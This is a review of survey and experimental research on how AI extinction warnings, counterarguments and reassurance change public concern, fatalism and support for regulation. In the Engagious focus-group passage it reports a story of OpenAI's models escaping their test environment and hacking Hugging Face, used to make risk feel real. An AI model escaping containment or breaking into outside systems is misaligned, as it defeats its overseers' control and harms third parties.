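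In the main round, roughly 100 people became more worried and 75 became less worried. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. So the evidence that the arguments alone made people more worried is weaker than the evidence that the first round made people less worried, even though the main round was more than 12 times as large.

But the sign test can't show why people changed their estimates. Grace thinks the counterarguments were responsible, which is a natural guess, but nobody randomly assigned participants to see them. The rounds took place at different times with different people, and other things may have changed between them. In the first group, 70% changed their estimate, compared with 35% in the main round, which hints at another cause. Counterarguments could explain why people lowered their estimates, but it's less obvious why they would double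 the share who changed them at all.

The way people entered their answers could explain some of that. Grace and Young used text boxes, sliders and buttons marked with ranges. Answers changed much more in both directions with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who used buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything.

Some people may also have lowered their estimates just because they had a second chance to answer. The average starting estimate across the poll was 24%, but the median was 11%, so some people must have started very high. Someone who hastily enters 80% will often choose a smaller number on reflection, whatever they read in between. A comparison group that answered twice without reading anything would have shown how often this happens.

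Grace and Young included a control argument, which made the results harder to interpret. They introduced it as an argument that AI "might threaten humanity", but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third worst of the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. These rankings are rough because each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round. Still, if a text about music performs much like real arguments about extinction, some participants were probably reacting to the introduction or not reading closely. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

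The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that people moved toward 5%, which the argument gave as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. This is plausible, since more than half of participants started above 5%. If it's right, a reporter who cites 5% as a warning may calm readers whose own estimates were higher.

### Counterarguments with a reply

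Another commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response, to see whether the drop would disappear. No later round of the poll tried this, but an event at Harvard in March 2026 did something similar in front of an audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and giving Soares a chance to answer each one. One counterargument was that large language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

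In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A sign test on the people who changed their estimates gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so chance is a very poor explanation for the split.

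The two studies fit research on two-sided messages, which predicts that unanswered counterarguments lower concern and answered ones strengthen the warning. But the studies differ in so many other ways that the match could be a coincidence. The people who came to hear about a book with that title were not typical, and their median estimate began at about 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts poll. They also heard far more from Soares than from any critic. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, although their poll was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results would overstate how persuasive the event was.

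The results varied with how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the result for newcomers matters for news because most readers of a general newspaper are closer to that group than to the experts.

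### Headlines about extinction, harm and benefits

Hoes and Gilardi avoided the main weakness of both studies by randomly assigning participants to groups. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. The second included 1,500 people from Britain, and everyone else was American.

The researchers took real headlines and opening paragraphs about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Each treatment group saw only one kind of item (existential risk, immediate harms or benefits), and a control group saw none.

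The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests at the usual threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

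| What people rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
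| Severity of immediate harms if they occurred | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The effect is clearest for existential risk, with an average rise of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. That is the same average as if 28 readers in 100 had moved up one step and the rest hadn't moved. The rise is modest, but it came from reading just five headlines and their opening paragraphs.

The wording of the capability question makes this result harder to apply to reassurance. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, but someone could believe that AI will one day be capable of destroying humanity but never will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and severity. The distinction matters for reassurance because "current AI is dumb" is a claim about capability, while "AGI is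 far away" should mainly lower people's estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe within ten years.

The positive headlines promoted AI's benefits, so they didn't test reassurance about its risks. A reader can believe both that AI detects cancer and that it will escape human control. The article's main text gives regression estimates only for the existential headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could check whether the positive headlines reduced fear. No group saw both a warning and a reassurance, so the data can't show what happens when one follows the other.

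In the third experiment, people in every group rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones and thought AI was less capable of causing them. This suggests a limit on how much a reassuring expert can reduce worry, since readers who already doubt that AI will kill everyone are less worried to begin with.

### How much do warnings raise concern?

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys suggesting that warnings about AI affect readers, which would give a calming quotation something to counteract. The Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risks better known, asked 500 Americans and Dutch people about the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Each person then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

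In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average extinction estimate, percentage points | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| TIME (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | About 8 | 0.7 |
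| TIME (Barten and Yampolskiy) | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 4 | 0.9 |

Larger increases in people's estimates of extinction risk didn't always come with larger increases in concern. The two TIME pieces raised concern equally, but one raised the estimate nearly three times as much as the other. The Fox News video raised estimates about as much as the Economist did, but raised concern only half as much. With samples of 50, chance could explain some of these differences. Still, they suggest that a study of reassurance should measure both, because a skeptic might persuade readers to lower their estimates without making them less concerned.

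The Observatory attributes the differences between outlets partly to trust. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from the Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME had some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also had different content and speakers, and some were videos, so trust is only one possible reason. To separate these explanations, a study would have to show people the same story under different outlets' names.

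The Observatory had no control group, and one of its measures counted only increases in people's extinction estimates, treating a decrease as no effect. That measure would have counted 20% of participants in the main round of the AI Impacts poll as more aware, and the 15% who became less worried as unaffected. The averages don't have this problem, because they include people whose estimates fell.

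In a more recent test with frightening articles, answers to some questions also changed, but not all. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after giving them a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. The packet included the claim that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

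After reading a packet about catastrophe, people viewed AI's overall effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers used Bayes factors to measure how much better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for AI's overall effect and about 37 times better for safety testing. Results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. This is odd given the packet's subject, but the researchers used different statements about control before and after reading, which could have hidden a change.

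The fall in confidence about testing suggests that readers who have just seen warnings about how AI might go wrong may be less reassured to hear that companies test their systems.

The packet was a side test in a larger experiment on wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, either in human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. This hints that a reporter's decision to include a skeptic could matter more for reassurance than the exact phrasing, although Koehler's work on economists' comments shows that the order of two comments can also affect readers.

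Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that the kind of warning also matters. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy first told participants to worry about AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had called it dangerous. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. A few weeks later, Engagious replaced this argument with the story of OpenAI's models escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and they began to find future catastrophes more plausible.

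The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not have been the only reason it worked better. Engagious gives no counts, and the second round was partly an attempt to improve a message in favor of regulation. Still, the result suggests that calling a warning a sales pitch, a common reassurance, works against an executive's prediction but is a weak reply to something that has already happened. Another common reassurance, "It was only a test," would be more relevant, but Engagious didn't report trying it. It did try a script of optimistic promises about health, food and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of them.

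A message can also raise concern without getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them of any theme, in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. The researchers work for organizations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to learn which messages fail. If extinction warnings rarely move people to act, reassurance about extinction may not reduce action much either, even if it lowers concern.

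### What if people hear that AI is decades away?

An experiment on jobs comes closest to testing whether the claim that AGI is far away reassures people. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). The forecasts differed only in their date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

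In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read the most distant of three forecasts, 2060, were not the least worried. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. The three forecasts together raised concern compared with no forecast, but when each was tested separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry about losing jobs.

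ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who read the 2060 forecast worried more about job losses within the next decade than people who read the 2026 one. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 seemed more credible. In March 2024, an office worker might well have dismissed a forecast that AI could replace everyone in the office within two years.

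Credibility is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The result for 2060 could also be partly luck. If one date has a significant effect and another doesn't, that is weak evidence that their effects differ, because the two results may fall just either side of the significance threshold.

The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about complacency, in which any mention of a distant date makes people relax. A forecast for 2060 is still a warning to someone who hadn't expected AI to take those jobs at all. But a news story usually quotes one person who expects AGI by 2028 and then another who says it is decades away, so readers can see the second date as a correction of the first. Menon and Zhang gave each person only one date, so nobody could feel relieved at seeing a nearer forecast corrected.

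Fear of job loss also differs from fear of extinction. A 60-year-old worker won't lose a job to automation in 2060 but might still care about grandchildren dying that year. Short forecasts have probably also become more credible since 2024. With AI writing most of the leading labs' code by late 2026, a two-year forecast may no longer seem ridiculous, so there may be more fear for a distant date to reduce.

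### Does good news calm people more than bad news alarms them?

Experiments with positive and negative stories suggest that good news about AI has narrower effects than bad news. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about either AI's environmental benefits or its environmental drawbacks, or to read nothing. The benefits included saving energy in buildings, and the drawbacks included using as much electricity as some countries. The table shows the average differences from the group that read nothing.

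| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

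People rated their belief about the environment on a scale from −100 to 100, and those who read nothing averaged 8.5. Both texts therefore shifted this belief a long way. But the negative text also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, while the positive text had no clear effect on that. If AI risk works the same way, a warning about one danger could make readers more pessimistic about AI as a whole, and reassurance about that danger would undo only part of the effect.

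The two texts were not quite comparable. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive one was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. A broader positive text might have had broader effects. Here too, no group read both texts, so the experiment shows how people respond to good or bad news alone, but not how they respond to good news after bad news.

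It also compared participants who read that the information came from a scientist with those who read that it came from a journalist, and found almost no difference. Reassurance from a named professor might therefore work no better than the same claim in a reporter's own words. This is uncertain, because people may care more about a speaker's expertise when the subject is extinction rather than electricity.

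Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested articles closer to news coverage. In the first of two German experiments, 862 people read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed uncertainty, possible harm and who would be accountable. People who read the progress version trusted AI more. In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labor shortages and later used a chatbot. Those who read the progress version were less afraid, and lower fear predicted better opinions of the chatbot.

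This supports the idea that a more positive story leaves readers less frightened. But everyone read either a progress article or a risk article, so we can't tell whether the first calmed readers, the second scared them, or both. Menon and Zhang could separate these effects because one of their groups read no forecast.

Many of the German participants also seem to have answered carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, but that would have removed about three quarters of the sample, so they relaxed the rule to five or more blocks before analyzing the results. Careless answers usually make real effects harder to detect, so the articles could have had a larger effect on attentive readers than the study measured.

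Reassurance often takes the form of a claim about what most experts think, like Dan Linna's in the ABC7 Chicago story. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested statements about scientific agreement in two experiments. In theory, such statements first raise people's estimates of how much scientists agree, which then changes their own beliefs and feelings. The results were consistent with this theory. The statements raised people's estimates of agreement, which was associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope, and these were associated with more support for AI research.

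Messages about what most experts say worked more through hope among people who thought scientists work together effectively, and more through beliefs among people who didn't. This suggests that the same message could reassure one reader emotionally and another by giving them a reason. But the messages were about using AI for socially good purposes, on which scientists may broadly agree. Experts are divided about extinction, so an accurate message about their views would have to describe that disagreement, and these experiments don't show how readers would respond to it.

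### What a single session can't show

One weakness of all this evidence is that participants may guess what researchers want and supply it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Before-and-after tests such as the Observatory's are especially vulnerable, because someone who gives a number, reads three frightening articles and then sees the same question again can easily work out which way the number is expected to move. Hoes and Gilardi's design is less vulnerable because they compared separate groups, but people who see five headlines about AI destroying humanity can still guess what the study is about.

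Such studies can still be informative even if some participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. In research on climate change, participants often read that 97% of scientists agree that people are causing it, and then estimate the agreement themselves, so they could simply repeat the number. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tested how much this matters by assuming that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please. Even under that strict assumption, the message corrected some people's mistaken beliefs. People who answered 97% also reported being more persuaded and changed their own beliefs slightly more than those who gave another number, which suggests they weren't only repeating it.

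Participants may give the answer they think researchers want, and this is harder to rule out when a study includes reassurance. A participant who reads a warning and then a skeptic's response gets two hints about the desired answer, and may follow the later one. The 21 people who lowered their estimates in the AI Impacts poll had read the counterarguments after the argument. Researchers would have to vary the order to separate persuasion from this kind of compliance.

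People also read more carefully in experiments than they normally would. Hou and colleagues tested participants on each article and removed anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right, which cut the sample from 900 to 815. Ordinary readers skim and may miss a skeptic who appears near the end, so an experiment like this could exaggerate the skeptic's effect.

A study that measures the effect of a single reading may also understate it. Hou and colleagues note that effects too small to detect in one session could still matter over years of exposure or across a very large audience.

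These tests also don't show how long any change lasts, since they mostly measured opinions in the same sitting. The Observatory didn't follow its participants, and says only that earlier research found about half of such effects tend to persist. To judge reassurance, it would be more useful to know whether the warning and the comfort fade at the same speed. If people remember "AI could kill everyone" and forget who disagreed, a balanced story might leave them as worried a month later as an alarming one would.

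No published experiment appears to have added a skeptic's quotation to a news story about AI risk for a random half of its readers. Articles that mix fear with hope, covered in the next section, are slightly different because the hope can rest on a solution to the danger instead of a claim that the danger is small. A direct test would need four groups: one that reads no article, one that reads the warning alone, one that reads the warning and the skeptic's quotation, and one that reads both plus a reply to the skeptic. Researchers would measure concern, probability estimates and support for policies immediately and again a month later.

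The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the skeptic cancels half of the 0.28-point rise that Hoes and Gilardi found, the test would have to be large enough to detect a difference of 0.14 points. Assuming answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.2, that would take nearly 1,200 people per group, or about 4,700 in all. The first round of the AI Impacts poll had only 40 people, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited slightly more than 4,700 for their third experiment alone.

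## Do warnings without reassurance make people fatalistic?

A warning without reassurance might make readers give up, just as too much reassurance might make them complacent. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may believe it and conclude that nothing anyone does will matter. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, an essay from 2026, therefore urges people who warn about AI to communicate "in ways that build rather than foreclose collective action". The essay argues for this without presenting data, but researchers have tested a similar idea for decades with messages about smoking, HIV and cancer.

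Fatalism is easy to confuse with denial because both can lead people to do nothing. A fatalist believes the danger is real and sees no way to stop it, while a person in denial plays the danger down or avoids thinking about it. A fatalist would probably give a high estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, and a person in denial a low one. The best-known theory of why frightening messages fail is mainly about denial.

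### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out this theory in 1992 and called it the extended parallel process model. It describes how people respond to a frightening message, step by step:

1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message and the process stops, as *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences* explains.
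2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy. This has two parts: whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, they try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or getting vaccinated. If it seems low, they try to control their fear instead. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, they may avoid the subject, reject the message or minimize the threat.

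ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from a US consortium of universities, gives the reasoning behind the last step. People badly want to feel less afraid of a scary risk, and if they can't reduce the risk itself, they can still distance themselves from it or deny it.

Extinction from AI looks like a hard case for this theory. The harm could hardly be worse, and an individual has little control over most of the possible responses, such as a treaty or a testing law. A reader who takes the threat seriously may therefore judge efficacy to be low, and the theory predicts that this reader will turn away.

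Reassurance and efficacy messages would affect different steps. "AGI is far away" makes the threat seem smaller, so a reader who believes it may stop at step 1. "Mandatory testing could catch dangerous models" makes a response seem more likely to work without making the threat seem smaller. Either message could reduce the reader's distress, but only the second gives them a reason to act.

The theory also treats fatalism more as a cause than as a result. Frightened people fall into denial when they believe nothing can be done, and they may have believed that before they read any warning. To show that warnings create fatalism, researchers would need evidence that reading them makes people less confident in the available responses, not just that people fail to act.

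The idea that fear can backfire is older than Witte's theory. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming messages: not paying attention, becoming aggressive toward the person giving the warning, and avoiding or minimizing the threat. A news story that quotes a critic calling the warning a sales pitch could make the aggressive reaction easier by giving a frightened reader a reason to reject the message. If so, some reassurance would encourage denial instead of preventing it, though this is speculation.

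### Do frightening messages backfire?

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments on frightening messages with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. To put different outcomes on one scale, the researchers used a standard measure of effect size:

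d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d means the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behavior in the recommended direction. The average d was 0.29, so if scores follow a bell curve, the typical person in the frightened group ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

The researchers then tested two versions of the claim about efficacy. In the strong version, frightening messages backfire unless they include an efficacy statement, which tells people that a response works or that they can carry it out. In the weak version, frightening messages only work less well without one. The results supported the weak version. The average effect was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and 0.21 for messages without one. Frightening messages did not reliably backfire under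 any of the conditions the researchers examined.

The average does not rule out that some people gave up. The effects varied a great deal between experiments, and some were negative. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, not significant).

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished self-efficacy from response efficacy. They also distinguished messages that omitted efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it, which matters here because the latter most resemble a fatalistic warning.

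| What the frightening message told people | Comparisons | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The response works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| The response may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| They can carry it out | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether they can | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to carry out | 10 | 0.09 (not significant) |

One message in the "may not work" group warned people that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. On average, messages in this group still moved people slightly toward the recommended behavior. That does not fit well with the theory, which predicts that a frightening threat and a doubtful remedy will produce denial. Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about the result because few studies have tested such messages. Part of the reason is that researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in protecting themselves.

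Telling people that the response works seems to help more than telling them that they can carry it out, which added little. But researchers nearly always varied the two messages together, and only one of the 84 papers varied them independently, so self-efficacy (people's belief that they can carry out the response) may matter more than these averages suggest.

The strongest evidence for efficacy comes from 19 comparisons in which researchers varied both the fear and the efficacy information. Among people who received the frightening version, those who also received efficacy information scored 0.79 higher on average than those who received none or received discouraging information, which is a large effect.

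The two meta-analyses are not independent, because they share an author, Dolores Albarracín, and more than half of the samples in the first also appear in the second. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) is less favorable to fear appeals. It reviewed six meta-analyses and argued that the experimental evidence goes against using threatening health information.

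Part of the disagreement is about which studies should count. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behavior, not just intentions. Only six studies qualified, and in those, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. The two camps disagree about whether a frightening message without efficacy does a little good or none, but both find that efficacy helps.

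The emphasis on behavior is reasonable. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

These results may not apply well to AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, where people can usually act alone. The average effect was only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, which are closer to AI policy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for similar topics, but they also counted changes in attitude, while Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behavior. Frightening messages about shared problems may therefore change what people think more than what they do. This gives us reason to expect little action from a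 warning about AI, but it isn't evidence that the warning makes people feel helpless.

### A frightening article, a hopeful one and a mixture

Roniger tested the question on AI itself in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read no article. The other three each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped human control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

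| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk from AI | Highest after the fear article, then mixed, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher in all three groups than with no article; no significant differences among the three |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Higher after the fear and hope articles than with no article, by a small amount |

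The fear article had its clearest effect at the ends of the seven-point risk scale. Of the people who read it, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Its readers were also only a third as likely as those who read nothing to call the risk "extremely low".

People who read the fear article were more willing to read or talk about AI risk, and they supported a pause the most. This counts against the idea that a warning without reassurance makes most people turn away in denial. It is weaker evidence against fatalism, because supporting a pause in a survey takes little effort, and a person could support one while expecting it to fail.

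*Effective AI Outreach* reports a similar result from a pilot study. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, so the pilot adds only a little to Roniger's evidence.

The hope article produced slightly more support for regulation than the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Roniger's analysis linked the extra support to readers seeing regulation as more effective and the article as more credible. The difference in perceived effectiveness could mean that the hope article raised readers' confidence in regulation, that the fear article lowered it, or both, but only a drop caused by the fear article would be fatalism.

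The fear article's lower credibility also has two possible explanations. Rejecting a message is one of the defensive reactions in Witte's theory, so some readers may have doubted the article because it frightened them. But they may also have noticed that it was one-sided and reasonably trusted it less.

The hopeful text described work to reduce the danger rather than saying the danger was remote, so the experiment compares a fear message with an efficacy message. An article that raised fear but also described the danger as remote might have had quite different effects.

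People who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause, and the two articles containing hope raised perceived risk less than the fear article did. Some readers may have taken the description of safety work to mean that someone was already dealing with the problem.

Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution. The study was a first of this kind, done over one summer, and Roniger reports testing too many things without firm hypotheses and struggling to choose statistical methods. The study used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the writing could have caused the differences. Roniger measured readers' emotions to reduce this problem, but emotions and opinions can go together without one causing the other.

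### Why did extinction come last?

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations seems to suggest the opposite, since existential risk ranked last of six themes. They wrote three messages for each theme. In October 2025, each participant answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages. Participants picked the most and least compelling message in each set, where "compelling" meant likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative.

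This method is good at ranking messages because it doesn't let people rate everything highly. For the same reason, it can't show whether any message works. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages would still have to name a least compelling one 15 times, and the extinction messages could come last. The method would also make someone unmoved by all of them choose a most compelling one 15 times. To find out whether extinction messages discourage people, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message and a question about how likely people were to act.

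With three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a single line about AI as a therapist, and without it the theme's score was about zero. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to fear of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by avoiding the reminder and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. The researchers argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off this defense. They acknowledge that they inferred this from other topics and have no direct experimental evidence for it about AI.

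The experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected allow a partial test, because 89 of the samples used messages containing the word "death". When the outcome was measured on the same day, those messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without the word. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated two averages as different only if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and these overlap slightly (0.04 to 0.27 and 0.25 to 0.44). That rule is stricter than necessary. The gap of 0.18 is about 2.4 times its standard error, and a ratio above roughly two normally counts as significant.

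Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message on the day people read it. But the two sets of messages came from different experiments on different topics, so something else could explain the gap. The messages that mentioned death also still had an average effect above zero that day. In the 14 samples that measured outcomes more than two weeks later, messages mentioning death had an average effect of 0.35.

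Extinction may have ranked last simply because it feels abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues also make this argument, noting that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* gives this argument some support. In that study, every story about AI harm raised concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than stories about large numbers of people. Readers who find extinction hard to picture aren't necessarily in denial about it, and telling them it is far off would make it even harder to picture.

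Low efficacy is a problem for messages about jobs as well as extinction. Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, but people in the Seismic focus groups rarely connected political action with the threat to their own jobs. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Looking for helplessness

Focus groups offer a little evidence of how people talk when a warning comes with remedies. In the sessions Engagious held in July and August 2026, participants heard about AI's current, emerging and possible future dangers, and then about specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The Hugging Face break-in horrified many participants in the second round, but they did not give up on regulation. Liberals were receptive to the policies, and conservatives accepted them grudgingly, preferring specific measures to "more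 regulation" in general.

Participants did doubt that the remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the US regulated itself. These doubts are a form of low response efficacy, but they led most of those men to support a different remedy, a binding international agreement, rather than to despair.

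Everyone in these small groups heard the remedies as well as the warning, so the sessions can't show how the warning alone would have affected people. In the first round, people supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that the warning wasn't the main reason for their support.

Participants in the Seismic focus groups expressed something closer to fatalism. They described AI and technological change as things that happen to them, which the researchers call disempowering. But they were talking about technology in general, not reacting to a warning about extinction. If many people already feel this way, leaving out the warnings would not make them less fatalistic.

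No published experiment appears to have measured directly whether warnings about AI make people feel helpless. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, measured how dangerous people thought AI was, but a fatalist and someone ready to campaign for a new law could both rate the danger as high. Researchers could tell them apart by also asking how much people agree with a statement such as "Nothing people do now will make much difference to whether AI causes a catastrophe." If a warning raised both perceived risk and agreement with that statement, it would be causing fatalism. If perceived risk fell, denial would be a more likely explanation.

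### Reassurance or efficacy?

For someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that nothing can be done, the evidence favors information about a workable response over reassurance. Such information addresses the belief that nothing can be done, and in the health experiments it made frightening messages more effective. Telling this person that AGI is decades away might bring some relief, but it doesn't address that belief, so the helplessness could return if the person stops believing the date.

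A news story can say that a response works without implying that readers can personally stop a catastrophe, which would usually be untrue. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people the response works was what helped. For AI, a reporter could explain what government testing would look for, who could block a dangerous model and what similar rules have achieved in other industries. Readers would then know of a policy they could choose to support.

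An efficacy message becomes reassurance when it suggests that someone is already handling the danger, as Rishi Sunak's comments on the 2023 extinction statement did. Roniger's hopeful article may have reassured readers slightly, since feeling hopeful was associated with less support for a pause.

Reporters also don't need to exaggerate how well a remedy would work. Legally required tests might miss dangerous behavior, and a treaty might be hard to verify. In the health experiments, frightening messages that described weaknesses in the remedy were still slightly persuasive on average, so there is little reason to think that an honest account of a policy's limits would make readers despair.

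## What does reassurance do to trust?

Reassurance that turns out to be wrong can leave people unprepared and less willing to believe what they hear next. Crisis communication advisers often cite this loss of trust as a reason not to over-reassure the public. Most of the evidence comes from disasters and experiments on COVID-19, and very little comes from news about AI.

### The case against over-reassurance

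Officials often have to describe a danger before anyone knows how serious it is, so some of their statements will be wrong. Sandman (2003), in *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy*, gives them three options. They can err on the reassuring side, make a best guess that is equally likely to be too reassuring or too alarming, or err on the alarming side. Sandman recommends the third because officials who have to announce that things are worse than they thought lose much of their credibility the first time and all of it the second. They lose much less credibility when they announce that things are better than they thought.

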